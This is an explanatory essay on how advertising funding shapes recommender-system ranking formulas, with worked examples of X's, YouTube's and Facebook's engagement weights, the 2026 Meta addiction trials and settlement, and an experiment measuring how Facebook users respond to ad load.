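# Recommender Systems Paid For by Advertising: How the Business Model Shapes What They Recommend

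## How recommender systems choose and who pays for them

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person by predicting how that person will respond to them. The items can be videos, songs, news stories, products, job openings, accounts to follow or ads. YouTube, Netflix, Spotify, Amazon, Instagram and X all use such systems to assemble most of the first screen each user sees. Search engines also select and order items, but they start from a query the person has typed. A recommender system usually has no query, so it relies on what the operator has recorded about the person and the circumstances of the visit.

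Advertisers pay for many of these services, so most people use them for free. Critics argue that this business model changes the software's recommendations for the worse. Their argument depends on how the software chooses what to recommend and on who buys what from whom.

### From a vast pool to one screen

Most large recommender systems work in the same few stages. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes these stages, drawing on the experience of co-authors who work on such systems at large companies. The system starts with a pool of everything the operator could show, except what its moderators have removed. The pool can run to billions of items, too many to examine one by one while a person waits, so a fast, rough filter first selects candidates, typically a few hundred to a few thousand. Engineers tune this filter to let in too many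 items rather than too few. A slower model then scores each candidate, using dozens or hundreds of signals about the item, the person and the context. The score typically reflects how likely the person is to click, watch, comment or share, and the items with the highest scores go to the top. Many systems then make one more pass that compares the items with one another, for instance to stop a single source or topic from filling the screen.

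X, formerly Twitter, makes these stages unusually easy to follow because it has published code for its main feed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that the first release of 2026 came on January 20, ten days after X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to open the code behind both ordinary and advertising posts. According to the description that X (2026) published with a later release in May, some candidates are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from the whole network, where the software has to guess which posts might interest the user.

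The system finds candidate posts by turning the user's history into a list of numbers, turning every post into another list of the same length, and looking for posts whose lists closely match the user's. It measures the match with the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. In an invented example, a user's list is (0.9, 0.1), where the first entry stands roughly for football and the second for cooking. A football post at (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and a recipe at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18, so the football post becomes a candidate. Real lists are much longer (256 numbers in the small model that X released), and their entries don't have such clear labels.

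Filters then drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked. For each remaining post, a larger model estimates the probability of fifteen separate actions, among them liking, replying, sharing, lingering, muting the author and reporting the post. A ranking formula combines these probabilities into one score, using a weighted sum. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned reading of the code that X published in August 2026, reports that the software gathers a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 and shows 35. It keeps 15 extra because checks for spam and violent material run after the ranking and remove some posts.

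The software records whatever the person then does and uses that record to describe them the next time it scores posts. The pooled records of all users also serve as training data, so one person's clicks change what the software offers to strangers. Because people are responding to items the software selected, recommendations and behaviour form a feedback loop.

### What the software chooses and what the user chooses

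In 1998, when recommender systems were new, Stohr and Viswanathan, in *Recommendation Systems*, distinguished technologies that automate decisions, such as a stock-control program that reorders parts, from those that support decisions people make. They classed recommender systems as decision support, along with restaurant guides and knowledgeable friends. They contrasted these with another researcher's proposal for an "electronic butler", which would infer from past purchases what a household needs and buy some of it without asking.

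By that division, a feed is still a support, since nobody has to tap on anything. But the reader of a restaurant guide can easily come across restaurants it leaves out, whereas a feed's user is unlikely to see a post that isn't among the 35. If a million posts were eligible, to take a round figure for illustration, narrowing them to 35 would take about fifteen halvings, and narrowing those to the one post the user opens would take about five more. By this count, the software does three quarters of the choosing. The count is crude because it treats every post as a live option, when most of the million would never have tempted this user. It does show that the software automates the selection of options, while the user still makes the final choice.

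How options are presented matters even when a person can see them. *Agents to the Rescue?* (West, Ariely and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment with online wine shops that made some kinds of information easier to use than others. Shoppers who could easily compare quality cared less about price and were happier with the wine when they later drank it. *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (2020) treats recommendation as a form of nudging, which means steering people by changing how choices appear, without forbidding anything.

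Users keep some control over what they are offered. They can search, follow and mute, and some of the posts X considers showing them come from accounts they chose to follow. They have less to do on a music service such as Pandora, which assembles a playlist and plays the next song unless the listener steps in.

### From ratings to recorded behaviour

Early recommender systems relied on people's stated opinions. Boehmer, Jung and Wash, in *Recommender Systems*, date the modern kind to 1992, when Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto built Tapestry to help employees cope with email. Users proposed topics and sorted messages under them, and colleagues could then filter by those topics. Tapestry also considered how popular a message was with its other recipients. Resnick and Varian (1997), in *Recommender Systems*, define a recommender system as one that combines recommendations supplied by people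 and directs them to suitable recipients. Resnick had worked on GroupLens, which did this for Usenet, the discussion boards of the early internet. Readers rated articles, and the software predicted a reader's rating of a new article from the ratings of people with similar tastes, a method known as collaborative filtering.

Ratings were always scarce. *GroupLens* (1997) reports that the designers insisted on single-keystroke ratings because users would spend hardly any time rating articles. Firms could get more feedback from customers who had a reason to give it. Stohr and Viswanathan mention First!, a news service whose business clients rated each article's relevance as high, medium or low. The service reportedly raised the share of relevant articles to as much as 80%.

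Users supply behavioural data without extra effort, and companies tried early on to use it instead. The video rental chain Blockbuster tested a system in its shops that recommended ten films based on a customer's past rentals. It failed, and Blockbuster withdrew it. According to West and colleagues, the system collected no information on whether customers had liked the films they rented, and it could not distinguish between family members who shared a card. They concluded that past choices can be a poor guide to what people will want, and that a recommender should also ask people afterwards what they thought.

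For some years, the industry continued to ask users for ratings. In 2006 Netflix released a large set of customers' film ratings and offered a million dollars to anyone who could improve its recommender system by 10%. A team won in 2009. But on services where people scroll through hundreds of items a day, ratings accumulate more slowly than data on clicks and seconds watched. X now describes a model that determines relevance entirely from sequences of engagement, meaning recorded use of the service such as likes, replies, shares and time spent. Users can still give direct feedback by marking a post as not interesting, and the August code reserves the twelfth slot in the feed for an occasional survey.

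Clicks differed from ratings in kind as well as quantity. A rating is a judgement someone gives after reading or watching, while a click comes before and mostly reflects what the person expects from the headline or thumbnail.

### Who pays, and what they buy

What counts as a good recommendation depends on the business and on who pays for it. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi note in *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges* that an online shop may judge a recommendation by whether it leads to a purchase, while a news site may judge it by clicks.

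Advertisers buy access to people's attention, usually the attention of particular people. Ads reach them through targeting, which means using data about a person to choose which ads that person sees. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives Meta and Alphabet, the owners of Facebook and Google, as the leading examples. It explains that when advertisers pay by the click, profit depends on how well the company targets its ads and keeps people engaged.

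Subscribers pay by the month or year, so the operator earns nothing extra when a subscriber watches a fifth episode in one evening. It earns money when the subscriber renews. A recommender system for such a service should therefore aim at retention, but this is difficult in practice because, as Stray and colleagues observe, current designs handle outcomes far in the future poorly.

An online marketplace earns a commission from the seller on each completed sale, and a shop that sells its own stock earns its margin on each sale. Revenue is therefore tied most closely to recommendations in online shopping, where Stray and colleagues find that direct optimisation for profit has gone furthest. Sellers may also pay for a sponsored placement, which is a position in a list of recommendations or search results. This practice is nearly as old as the lists themselves, and by 1999 Amazon had caused a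 controversy by putting what it called "preferred advertisers" at the top of its recommendations.

Public funding comes with a remit. British households pay for the BBC through a licence fee, and in return it must inform and educate as well as entertain. Its recommender system doesn't have to sell anything, but the BBC still has to show results, and audience figures are easier to produce than evidence that people are better informed.

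Many companies mix these sources. Hybrid platforms such as Spotify and YouTube earn money from both advertisers and subscribers, and they offer the same catalogue to paying and non-paying users.

### One system for content, another for ads

An ad-funded feed usually runs two recommender systems. One picks the posts and videos that people came for, which the industry calls organic content. The other picks the ads. Boehmer and colleagues count targeted advertising as a recommender system, and it goes through the same stages as organic recommendation. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes retrieving and ranking thousands of ads within milliseconds.

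The content system and the ad system often have different objectives. The content system predicts whether a person will watch or reply, while the ad system predicts whether the person will click on an ad or "convert", which means doing what the advertiser wants, such as buying or signing up. Their material also comes from different sources. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) contrasts recommender systems, which make predictions about many goods on a platform, with advertisements, which are meant to persuade people to buy one good or one brand. An ad recommender combines the two by making predictions about many messages, each of which someone has paid for in order to persuade.

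The systems that rank ads and organic posts draw on much of the same data. Meta (2025) describes a large model called GEM that improves the predictions of its other ad models. Meta trains it on how people interact with both ads and organic posts, using histories of up to thousands of events per person. Lingering on camping videos therefore helps determine which ads a user sees. Meta credits the model with 5% more ad conversions on Instagram and 3% more on the Facebook feed in the second quarter of 2025. The company also anticipates a single model that would rank organic content and ads together.

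The two systems also compete for space on the screen. *Efficient and Practical Approximation Algorithms for Advertising in Content Feeds* (2025) starts from the observation that each ad in a feed reduces the number of items a person goes on to view, so an operator with no suitable ad may do better to show none and earn more later in the session. Search services face a similar trade-off. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) reports a 66-day randomised experiment in which more ads raised revenue but lowered engagement and total conversions from search.

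Ads can change the order of the posts around them. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's default software for inserting ads first sorts the ranked posts by whether an advertiser would mind appearing beside them. It then rearranges the posts so that ads appear beside suitable ones, and users see a slightly different order from the one the ranking formula produced.

### The argument against advertising finance

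Advertising finance means paying for a service by selling advertisers access to its users' attention. The case against it draws on several literatures, and its parts do not always appear together. The full argument is as follows.

1. Advertisers pay for attention. A service that lives on advertising earns more when people spend more time where the ads are.
2. So the operator builds its recommender system to raise engagement.
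3. Engagement departs from users' own interests. What keeps people watching and clicking is often not what they would want on consideration, or what does them good.
4. The system also makes people into consumers. It creates or strengthens wants for things that are for sale, where it could have served wants they already had.
5. Repeated use fixes people in existing roles. The software treats someone as a football fan, a new parent or a bargain hunter because of past behaviour, and goes on supplying what suits that role.

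Funding from advertising pushes recommendations toward holding users' attention and turning them into consumers, and away from what users themselves would want from the service.

*Foundations of Computational Agents* briefly covers the first three steps: social media companies maximise engagement and therefore profits, and people engage more with extreme views than with moderate, considered content. Milano and colleagues make a broader claim related to the fourth step, that recommender systems shape preferences as well as guide choices. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) raises a concern close to the fifth, describing systems that, to maximise engagement, recommend ever smaller sets of content that users already agree with.

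The premises need different kinds of evidence. Accounts and contracts can show what advertisers pay for, and code and internal documents can show what engineers built. Click logs alone can't show that engagement departs from people's interests, because that requires a view of what their interests are. Consumer-making concerns the ad recommender at least as much as the one that picks content. The premise about roles doesn't involve a payer. It rests on how the technology learns. Boehmer and colleagues explain that most recommender systems assume preferences don't change and infer them from past decisions. Someone who has watched horror films will get more horror films, and that can happen to a paying subscriber too.

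## Engagement and what ranking formulas reward

The argument's second premise is that an operator funded by advertising builds its recommender system to raise engagement. Engagement includes clicks, minutes watched, comments, shares and return visits, which don't always rise and fall together. A misleading headline gets many clicks but little viewing time, while people may spend hours watching a long film and hardly comment on it. Engineers must therefore decide how much each kind of engagement should count, and they write those weights into the ranking formula.

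### The weighted sum

For a person *u* and an item *i*, the general formula is:

score(*u*, *i*) = *w*₁*p*₁(*u*, *i*) + *w*₂*p*₂(*u*, *i*) + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ(*u*, *i*)

Each *p* is a response predicted by a model trained on past behaviour, either the probability of an action, such as a comment, or an expected amount, such as minutes watched. Each *w* is the weight that the operator chooses to give that response.

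In an invented example, a service gives each item 1 point per expected minute plus 15 points times the chance of a comment. Item A has 4 expected minutes and a 2% chance of a comment, while item B has 3 expected minutes and a 15% chance. The service then adds a third term, 10 points times the chance that the user will later call the item worthwhile, which is 80% for A and 30% for B.

| | Item A | Item B |
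|---|---|---|
| Minutes (weight 1) | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Comment (weight 15) | 0.30 | 2.25 |
| **Score on engagement alone** | **4.30** | **5.25** |
| Later called worthwhile (weight 10) | 8.00 | 3.00 |
| **Score with the third term** | **12.30** | **8.25** |

Adding the third term moves A ahead of B, although nothing about the user or the items has changed. This result doesn't depend on extreme weights. With minutes and comments alone, B wins whenever a comment is worth more than about 7.7 points. With a comment worth 15 points, A wins if the third term's weight is above 1.9. The 80% and the 30% are hard to get, because the operator has to ask some people what they found worthwhile and then predict everyone else's answers.

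Engineers usually choose weights by running A/B tests. They give a random share of users a feed with new weights, leave the other users' feeds unchanged, and compare the two groups on whatever measures the company cares about. A company's goals can therefore shape a formula without appearing in it. If managers judge these tests by total time spent, they will retain a weight on comments only if comments keep people on the service or bring them back.

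### YouTube's move from clicks to minutes

YouTube at first favoured videos that people were likely to click on. Uploaders learned to win clicks with misleading titles and thumbnails, and viewers gave up on such videos within seconds. In March 2012 the company changed its recommendations to favour watch time instead. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who had argued for the change, describes it in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018). Later in 2012 YouTube's managers set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, and reached it that October.

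Three Google engineers, Covington, Adams and Sargin, explained the mechanics in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). Their ranking model estimates how much watch time YouTube can expect each time it shows someone a video, counting zero when the person doesn't click. They adapted logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of an event. During training, a showing that led to a click counts in proportion to the time the person then watched, and a showing without a click counts once. The model therefore learns odds of roughly this size:

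odds = total watch time ÷ number of showings without a click

Suppose that YouTube shows an honest video 1,000 times and gets 20 clicks, each followed by 5 minutes of viewing. The odds are 100 ÷ 980, or about 0.102, close to the true average of 0.1 minutes per showing. A video with a misleading thumbnail gets 60 clicks from 1,000 showings, and each viewer leaves after a minute. Its odds are 60 ÷ 940, or about 0.064. The misleading video would win three to one on clicks, but it loses on watch time. (The approximation works because people ignore most of what they see, so the number of showings without a click is nearly the number of showings.)

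Watch time addressed the thumbnail problem by measuring what people do after they click. It also introduced a bias, because five minutes of a video that someone abandons halfway count for more than a two-minute video that answers the person's question. The 2016 paper describes the final ranking as generally a simple function of expected watch time, which engineers kept adjusting based on live A/B tests. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, a 2019 paper by another group of Google engineers, Zhao and colleagues, describes a broader formula. It multiplies together predictions of engagement and of signs of satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. Engineers still tuned the weights by hand.

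YouTube did sometimes choose to give up watch time. Goodrow recalls that when it stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, including one called "World's Worst Parents", watch time fell by half a percent within three weeks. The company kept the policy, and three months later, he says, watch time had recovered and grown. His account deserves some caution, since he was a manager writing in a book that celebrates ambitious targets. Still, it suggests that a policy like this would look like a failure in most A/B tests, because they are short.

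### Facebook's points for interaction

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, announced that its feed would put "meaningful social interactions" first. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The new objective favoured exchanges between people over passive viewing, especially of viral videos.

Three years later, Hagey and Horwitz reported the weights from internal documents in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021). A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30. Facebook then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. With these weights, a 1% chance of a significant comment adds 0.3 points, three times as much as a 10% chance of a like.

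People comment when a cousin has a baby and when a stranger insults their politics, and a formula that counts comments can't easily distinguish the two. Hagey and Horwitz describe an internal report in which a European political party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new formula. The figures are the team's own, and parties have other reasons to attack one another, but the report suggests that the weights influenced what people wrote as well as what Facebook showed.

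Merrill and Oremus's *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (Washington Post, 2021) reports that Facebook researchers found misinformation and low-quality news to be unusually common among posts that drew the "angry" emoji. Facebook gradually reduced the emoji's weight in its ranking formula, setting it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and they were as active as before. The old weight had therefore been doing harm with no measurable benefit to the company. Some of the harm that critics blame on the profit motive may come from errors in a formula that few people inside the company had reason to revisit.

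Facebook's data scientists also proposed removing the extra credit that the formula gave to posts likely to spread through long chains of sharing. The company did so for civic and health topics in 2020. According to an employee's note of a meeting with Zuckerberg, reported by Hagey and Horwitz, he would not go further if the change significantly reduced meaningful social interactions. Facebook had introduced that measure to improve the feed, but by then managers were trying to keep the number itself from falling.

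### X's published weights

Outsiders know YouTube's and Facebook's ranking formulas from papers and leaks, but they can read X's in its code. X, then called Twitter, first published its weights in March 2023. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, reports that a like was worth half a retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered 75. A predicted reply weighed 54 times as much as a predicted like. The formula also put a large negative weight on the chance that a user would mark a post as uninteresting. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* presents this as a welcome way for people to improve their own feeds, but warns that platforms change such weights often.

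The 2026 releases replaced most of that system. The final score is still a weighted sum, but according to the description released with the January code in xAI's *X algorithm*, the predictions now come from a model based on Grok, the chatbot made by X's sister company xAI. The 2023 code relied on hundreds of signals that engineers defined by hand, whereas helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* describes the May release as essentially one model with a small amount of code around it. The August release added the model's configuration and details of the core ranking system, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

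According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, that release gave a reply a weight of 5, copying a post's link 20, each second of viewing 0.004 and a report to the moderators −234. Each weight multiplies the chance that this particular viewer will take an action, not the number of other people who have taken it, so some users were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are also very rare, so their weight has to be large to have any effect.

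To compare the parts, suppose the model predicts that a post will get 30 seconds of viewing, with a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report.

- Viewing: 30 × 0.004 = 0.120
- Like: 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025
- Reply: 0.01 × 5 = 0.050
- Report: 0.0001 × −234 = −0.023

The total is about 0.17. Viewing time has by far the smallest weight but contributes the most, because people spend seconds on nearly every item but rarely reply. The live system may rescale its predictions first, so these proportions are only a rough indication. A list of weights is a poor guide to what a feed rewards unless one also knows how common each response is.

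X also raised the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other. In the example, this nearly doubles the total, to about 0.32. A friend's post that the viewer is unlikely to answer gains very little, so the change favours conversation between friends more than friends' posts in general. *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) reports a related change in July, when X began to favour replies from people the user follows.

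The weights kept changing through the autumn. Only the ratios between them affect the order of the feed, because multiplying every weight by the same number would leave it unchanged. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an X user's AI-assisted reading of the early December code, lists the penalty for a predicted "not interested" as 43.2 points in August and 55.72 in December. The weight of a like rose by a larger proportion, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from about 86 likes to about 79. It rose relative to the penalty for a report, which stayed at 234.

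Authors adapt to whatever the formula rewards, and X has had to respond. In November it added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says that a labelled post gets no credit for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm from the public code that the last setting needed for this was turned on. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study finding that the feed wrongly treats outrage as interest, a fault that is harder to label. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that in October Musk described work on better predictions of how long people view posts and which ones they read to the end. X had not explained how it would introduce these predictions or how much they would count. Finishing a post is arguably a better sign of interest than liking it, though both are forms of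 engagement.

### Meta's time goals in court

Published code shows a company's weights but not its reasons for choosing them. In 2026, lawsuits against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made some of these reasons public. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman whom the court called Kaley sued Meta and YouTube, claiming they had designed their apps to addict children. Her suit was a test case for about 1,600 similar ones.

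When Zuckerberg testified on February 18, the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, confronted him with his 2015 email seeking a 12% increase in time spent. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that Lanier also showed jurors later "milestones" in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. That is an increase of 15%. Zuckerberg had earlier told Congress that he did not give the Instagram team goals for increasing time spent. He told the jury that the company had once had such goals but that he had then decided against them, saying "we focused on utility and value instead". He said time spent was a proxy for whether people found the service valuable.

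In a deposition shown to jurors in a separate New Mexico case, Zuckerberg conceded that Meta had at first set goals for teenagers to spend more time on its platforms while it was trying to expand revenue (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). He called time spent "one of the major engagement goals" and said that the company had moved to other measures in 2017 or later. The 2015 email is consistent with that account, but the milestones are harder to reconcile with it because they run to 2026. They could have been forecasts rather than goals, though that distinction would matter less if managers judged product changes against them, and his testimony doesn't settle whether managers did.

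Zuckerberg's defence rests on what he called a basic assumption, that people do more of something if it is valuable to them. Lanier asked whether they also do more of something if it is addictive. Zuckerberg replied, "I'm not sure what to say to that," and added that he didn't think it applied here (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*). Useful and compulsive apps both produce long sessions, so time spent can't serve as evidence of value until something else, such as asking people, has ruled out compulsion.

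He also disputed the commercial motive, testifying that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue and asking why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. The 1% figure understates teenagers' value to Meta because it leaves out what they will be worth as adults. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* describes a 2020 company document which found that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook. A 2018 document recommended bringing children in as "tweens" to win with teenagers.

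In March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded Kaley a total of $6 million, of which Meta was to pay 70%. The verdict concerned the design of whole products, including features such as endless scrolling and automatic play, and their effect on one person. The jury didn't have to decide whether advertising had determined the weights in a ranking formula.

A larger case followed in Oakland, where dozens of states accused Meta of building features that drove compulsive use among children and of misleading the public about the risks. The trial opened on August 18. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*). The two sides settled eight days after the trial opened (PBS, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement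 with states in landmark trial*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment the same day, which gave Meta six months to change its products (PPC Land, 2026, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*).

*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) describes a settlement that gives users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must also silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts from these users, and submit to an independent auditor. It will pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years. According to EPIC, a privacy group, Meta will pay about 30% of the money only if TikTok and YouTube adopt matching restrictions and make matching payments. The daily limit would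 then fall to one hour.

The condition about rivals makes sense if these companies compete for users' time, since a service that limits its young users when its rivals don't may send them to another app. Meta must offer under-18s a feed that isn't personalised. The attorney general's list includes no other changes to the ranking formula and no limits on advertising, but it does restrict how long the formula can operate on a teenager each day.

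### How far the money explains the formula

YouTube, Facebook and X all depend largely on advertising revenue, and all three built ranking formulas from measures of engagement. Advertising may not be the reason, since services without advertisers do much the same. Netflix relied on what its subscribers watched during the many years when it carried no ads. The GroupLens researchers, who had no advertisers, found that predictions based on how long people spent reading were nearly as accurate as predictions based on their ratings.

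Operators turn to engagement because ratings are scarce and engagement is cheap to measure. If a million people each scroll past 35 posts, the operator gets 35 million records within seconds. If it asks each of them one question and 2% answer, it gets 20,000 opinions, from people who may not be typical. A model that must score thousands of posts for every visit needs the larger dataset. This reason doesn't depend on advertising, and an engineer at a charity would probably also start with clicks and time spent.

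So the presence of engagement in a formula is weak evidence about who pays. Company goals are better evidence, and Zuckerberg's deposition gives the critics solid support by linking Facebook's early goals for time spent to a period when it was trying to expand revenue. But in 2018 Facebook announced a change that it expected to reduce the time people spent on the service, and YouTube accepted a loss of watch time when it dropped tabloid videos. Critics can answer that both companies were protecting future advertising income, because people who tire of a service leave it. That may well be true, but it weakens the critics' premise, since a company that seeks engagement over ten years may choose quite different weights from one that seeks it over two weeks.

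Funding probably affects what an operator will give up more than what it measures. Suppose adding the "worthwhile" term from the invented example would cut viewing by 2%. An operator that shows ads at a steady rate would immediately lose about 2% of its ad revenue, unless advertisers paid more to reach more satisfied viewers. An operator funded by subscriptions would lose nothing until someone cancelled, and satisfied customers might cancel less often. Even if both used the same software and data, the ad-funded operator would have a reason to give the new term a lower weight.

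## Advertising as a price paid in attention

Most people pay Facebook no money, but they have to look at ads, or at least scroll past them, to reach the posts they came for. Economists treat those ads as a price. When the operator shows more ads, the price rises and some people use the service less. The size of that drop helps determine whether an ad-funded operator gains more by adding ads or by keeping people on the service longer.

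### From television to feeds

Anderson and Coate (2005), in *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, worked out this idea for television and radio. In their model, a viewer's benefit from a programme is:

benefit = β − γa − τλ

Here β is the value of a programme that suits the viewer perfectly, *a* is the number of ads, and γ is the nuisance of each ad. The last term, τλ, is a deduction for how far the programme is from the viewer's taste. Viewers pay no money, so the total nuisance of the ads, γa, is all they accept in exchange for the programme. Advertisers pay the broadcaster to reach viewers. The more ads the broadcaster carries, the lower the price of each one, because it has to sell the extra slots to advertisers with less to gain.

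Ideally, a broadcaster would run an ad whenever the advertiser gained more from reaching viewers than the viewers lost in annoyance. But a broadcaster seeking income takes that annoyance into account only if it makes viewers leave. When two channels compete, each adds ads until one more would raise its income per viewer by, for example, 1% and also drive 1% of its viewers to the other channel.

A broadcaster funded by advertising can run too many ads or too few. Suppose an ad is worth 1 cent per viewer to the advertiser and causes each viewer 4 cents' worth of annoyance. The broadcaster will still run it if viewers have nothing better to watch. If the ad is instead worth 3 cents and causes only 1 cent's worth of annoyance, the broadcaster may turn it down, because selling another slot would lower the price of all the others. Anderson and Coate note that many governments cap television advertising,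 but they knew of none that subsidised it.

### Three factors in advertising income

For a feed or a video service, advertising income is the product of three quantities:

advertising income = price per unit of ad exposure × ad load × time spent

Ad load is the share of what a user sees that is advertising. Suppose a person spends 30 minutes a day on a feed, ads take up 10% of that time, and advertisers pay 2 cents per minute of ad exposure. The operator earns 0.02 × 0.10 × 30 = $0.06 a day from that person.

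The price of an ad depends on what advertisers will bid, so the operator can raise it through better targeting but can't simply set it. The other ways to earn more are to show more ads or to keep people on the service longer. In the example, the operator could earn 20% more by raising the ad load to 12% or by keeping the person for 36 minutes. The operator can raise the ad load directly by inserting more ads, but relies largely on the recommender system that picks the posts and videos to keep the person longer.

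Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about 98%, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and that the average price per ad rose 14%. Together, these increases account for nearly all of the 26% growth in advertising revenue (1.10 × 1.14 ≈ 1.25). Daily users grew by 3%, so the average user saw about 7% more ads. Longer visits, more ads for the same amount of content, or both could explain that increase.

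The share of YouTube's income that comes from ads is harder to establish. YouTube earned $11.21 billion from ads in the same quarter, according to Rijo (2026), in *YouTube ad revenue gains 9% to $11.2bn, its slowest growth of 2026*. Its parent company, Alphabet, includes YouTube's income from paying users in a $14.29 billion total that also covers Google's other subscriptions and devices. Even if YouTube earned that whole total, ads would bring in 44% of its income, so the true share must be higher.

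YouTube's advertising revenue grew by 9%, its slowest rate of the year, even though YouTube accounted for a record 15.8% of the time Americans spent watching television in August. Alphabet didn't explain the slowdown. Revenue rises in proportion to viewing only if the price per ad and the number of ads per hour stay the same.

### An experiment with hidden and swapped ads

Outside researchers have difficulty studying how people respond to ad load, because operators decide how many ads each person sees. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social media advertising loads as prices*, solved this problem with a browser extension that changed Facebook's ads after the site had sent them. They recruited 1,810 adult users in the United States through ads on Facebook, which ensured that participants weren't already blocking ads there. They described the project as research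 on social media and didn't mention advertising.

For six weeks the extension only recorded what people saw and did. The researchers then assigned participants at random to four groups:

- **Hide (413 people):** the extension removed most ads from the feed.
- **Hide control (414):** the feed stayed as it was.
- **Replace (538):** the extension swapped the user's ads for ads that Facebook had chosen for other people, one for one and in the same positions.
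- **Replace control (445):** the extension went through the same procedure but replaced each ad with itself.

The last group was needed because the swapping had side effects, such as disabling comments on ads. Without that group, the researchers might have mistaken a reaction to the software for a reaction to the targeting. The main test lasted six weeks, and the extension kept running for about thirteen more.

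#### Different users, different ad loads

Before the extension changed anything, ads made up an average of 12.8% of the items in the feed on Facebook, 11.4% on X and 8.7% on Reddit. Some people saw far more ads than others, and 67% of the daily variation on Facebook came from fixed differences between users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues interpret this as price discrimination, meaning that the operator charges different customers different prices.

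Their model predicts that an operator will show fewer ads to people who would respond by leaving, and to people whose departure would make the service worse for many others. The data fit both predictions. Users the researchers estimated to be more sensitive to ads had an ad load nearly 2 percentage points lower than the rest, and users with many friends also saw fewer ads. This doesn't establish that Facebook sets ad loads on that basis, since a person may see few ads when few advertisers bid for their attention. Age was the best predictor among the traits the researchers tested, but explained only around 1% of the variation.

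#### What people did without ads

Hiding ads cut users' ad load by 82%. Their active time on Facebook rose by 6%, from about 11 minutes a day on the computer, and they viewed 9% more posts and comments. Dividing the 6% rise in time by the 82% cut in ad load gives an elasticity of about −0.07, so a 1% rise in ad load goes with a 0.07% fall in time.

The 6% increase, about 40 seconds a day, is uncertain: its margin of error runs from a fall of 4% to a rise of 16%. A second calculation, which puts less weight on a few very heavy users, gives a clearer increase and an elasticity of −0.16. By either estimate, people respond weakly to the number of ads. The response was no larger over the full nineteen weeks.

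Swapping the ads soon reduced clicks on them by a quarter of a standard deviation, but time on Facebook didn't clearly change during the first six weeks. Over the full nineteen weeks, it was 13% lower than in the control group. Under a stricter test that treats all of one person's days as related, this difference is not statistically significant in plain minutes, but it is in a calculation that gives less weight to heavy users. Taken at face value, showing users other people's ads affected their time on Facebook more than removing nearly all ads did. Users seem to tolerate ads that suit them but gradually tire of a feed full of ads that don't.

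### What the levers are worth

The calculation below uses these results to estimate how each change would affect an operator's income. It holds ad prices constant and sets income before the change at 100. The second row assumes that the elasticity of −0.07, which comes from removing ads, also applies to adding them.

| Change | Ad load | Time | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 82% of ads | × 0.18 | × 1.06 | 19 |
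| Show 10% more ads | × 1.10 | × 0.993 | 109 |
| Hold users 10% longer | × 1.00 | × 1.10 | 110 |
| Swap in other people's ads | × 1.00 | × 0.87 | 87 |

An operator that removed 82% of its ads would lose four fifths of its income. To make up the loss, it would need users to stay more than five times as long, about an hour a day instead of 11 minutes. The last row understates the damage from poor targeting, since advertisers would also pay less for ads that fewer people click.

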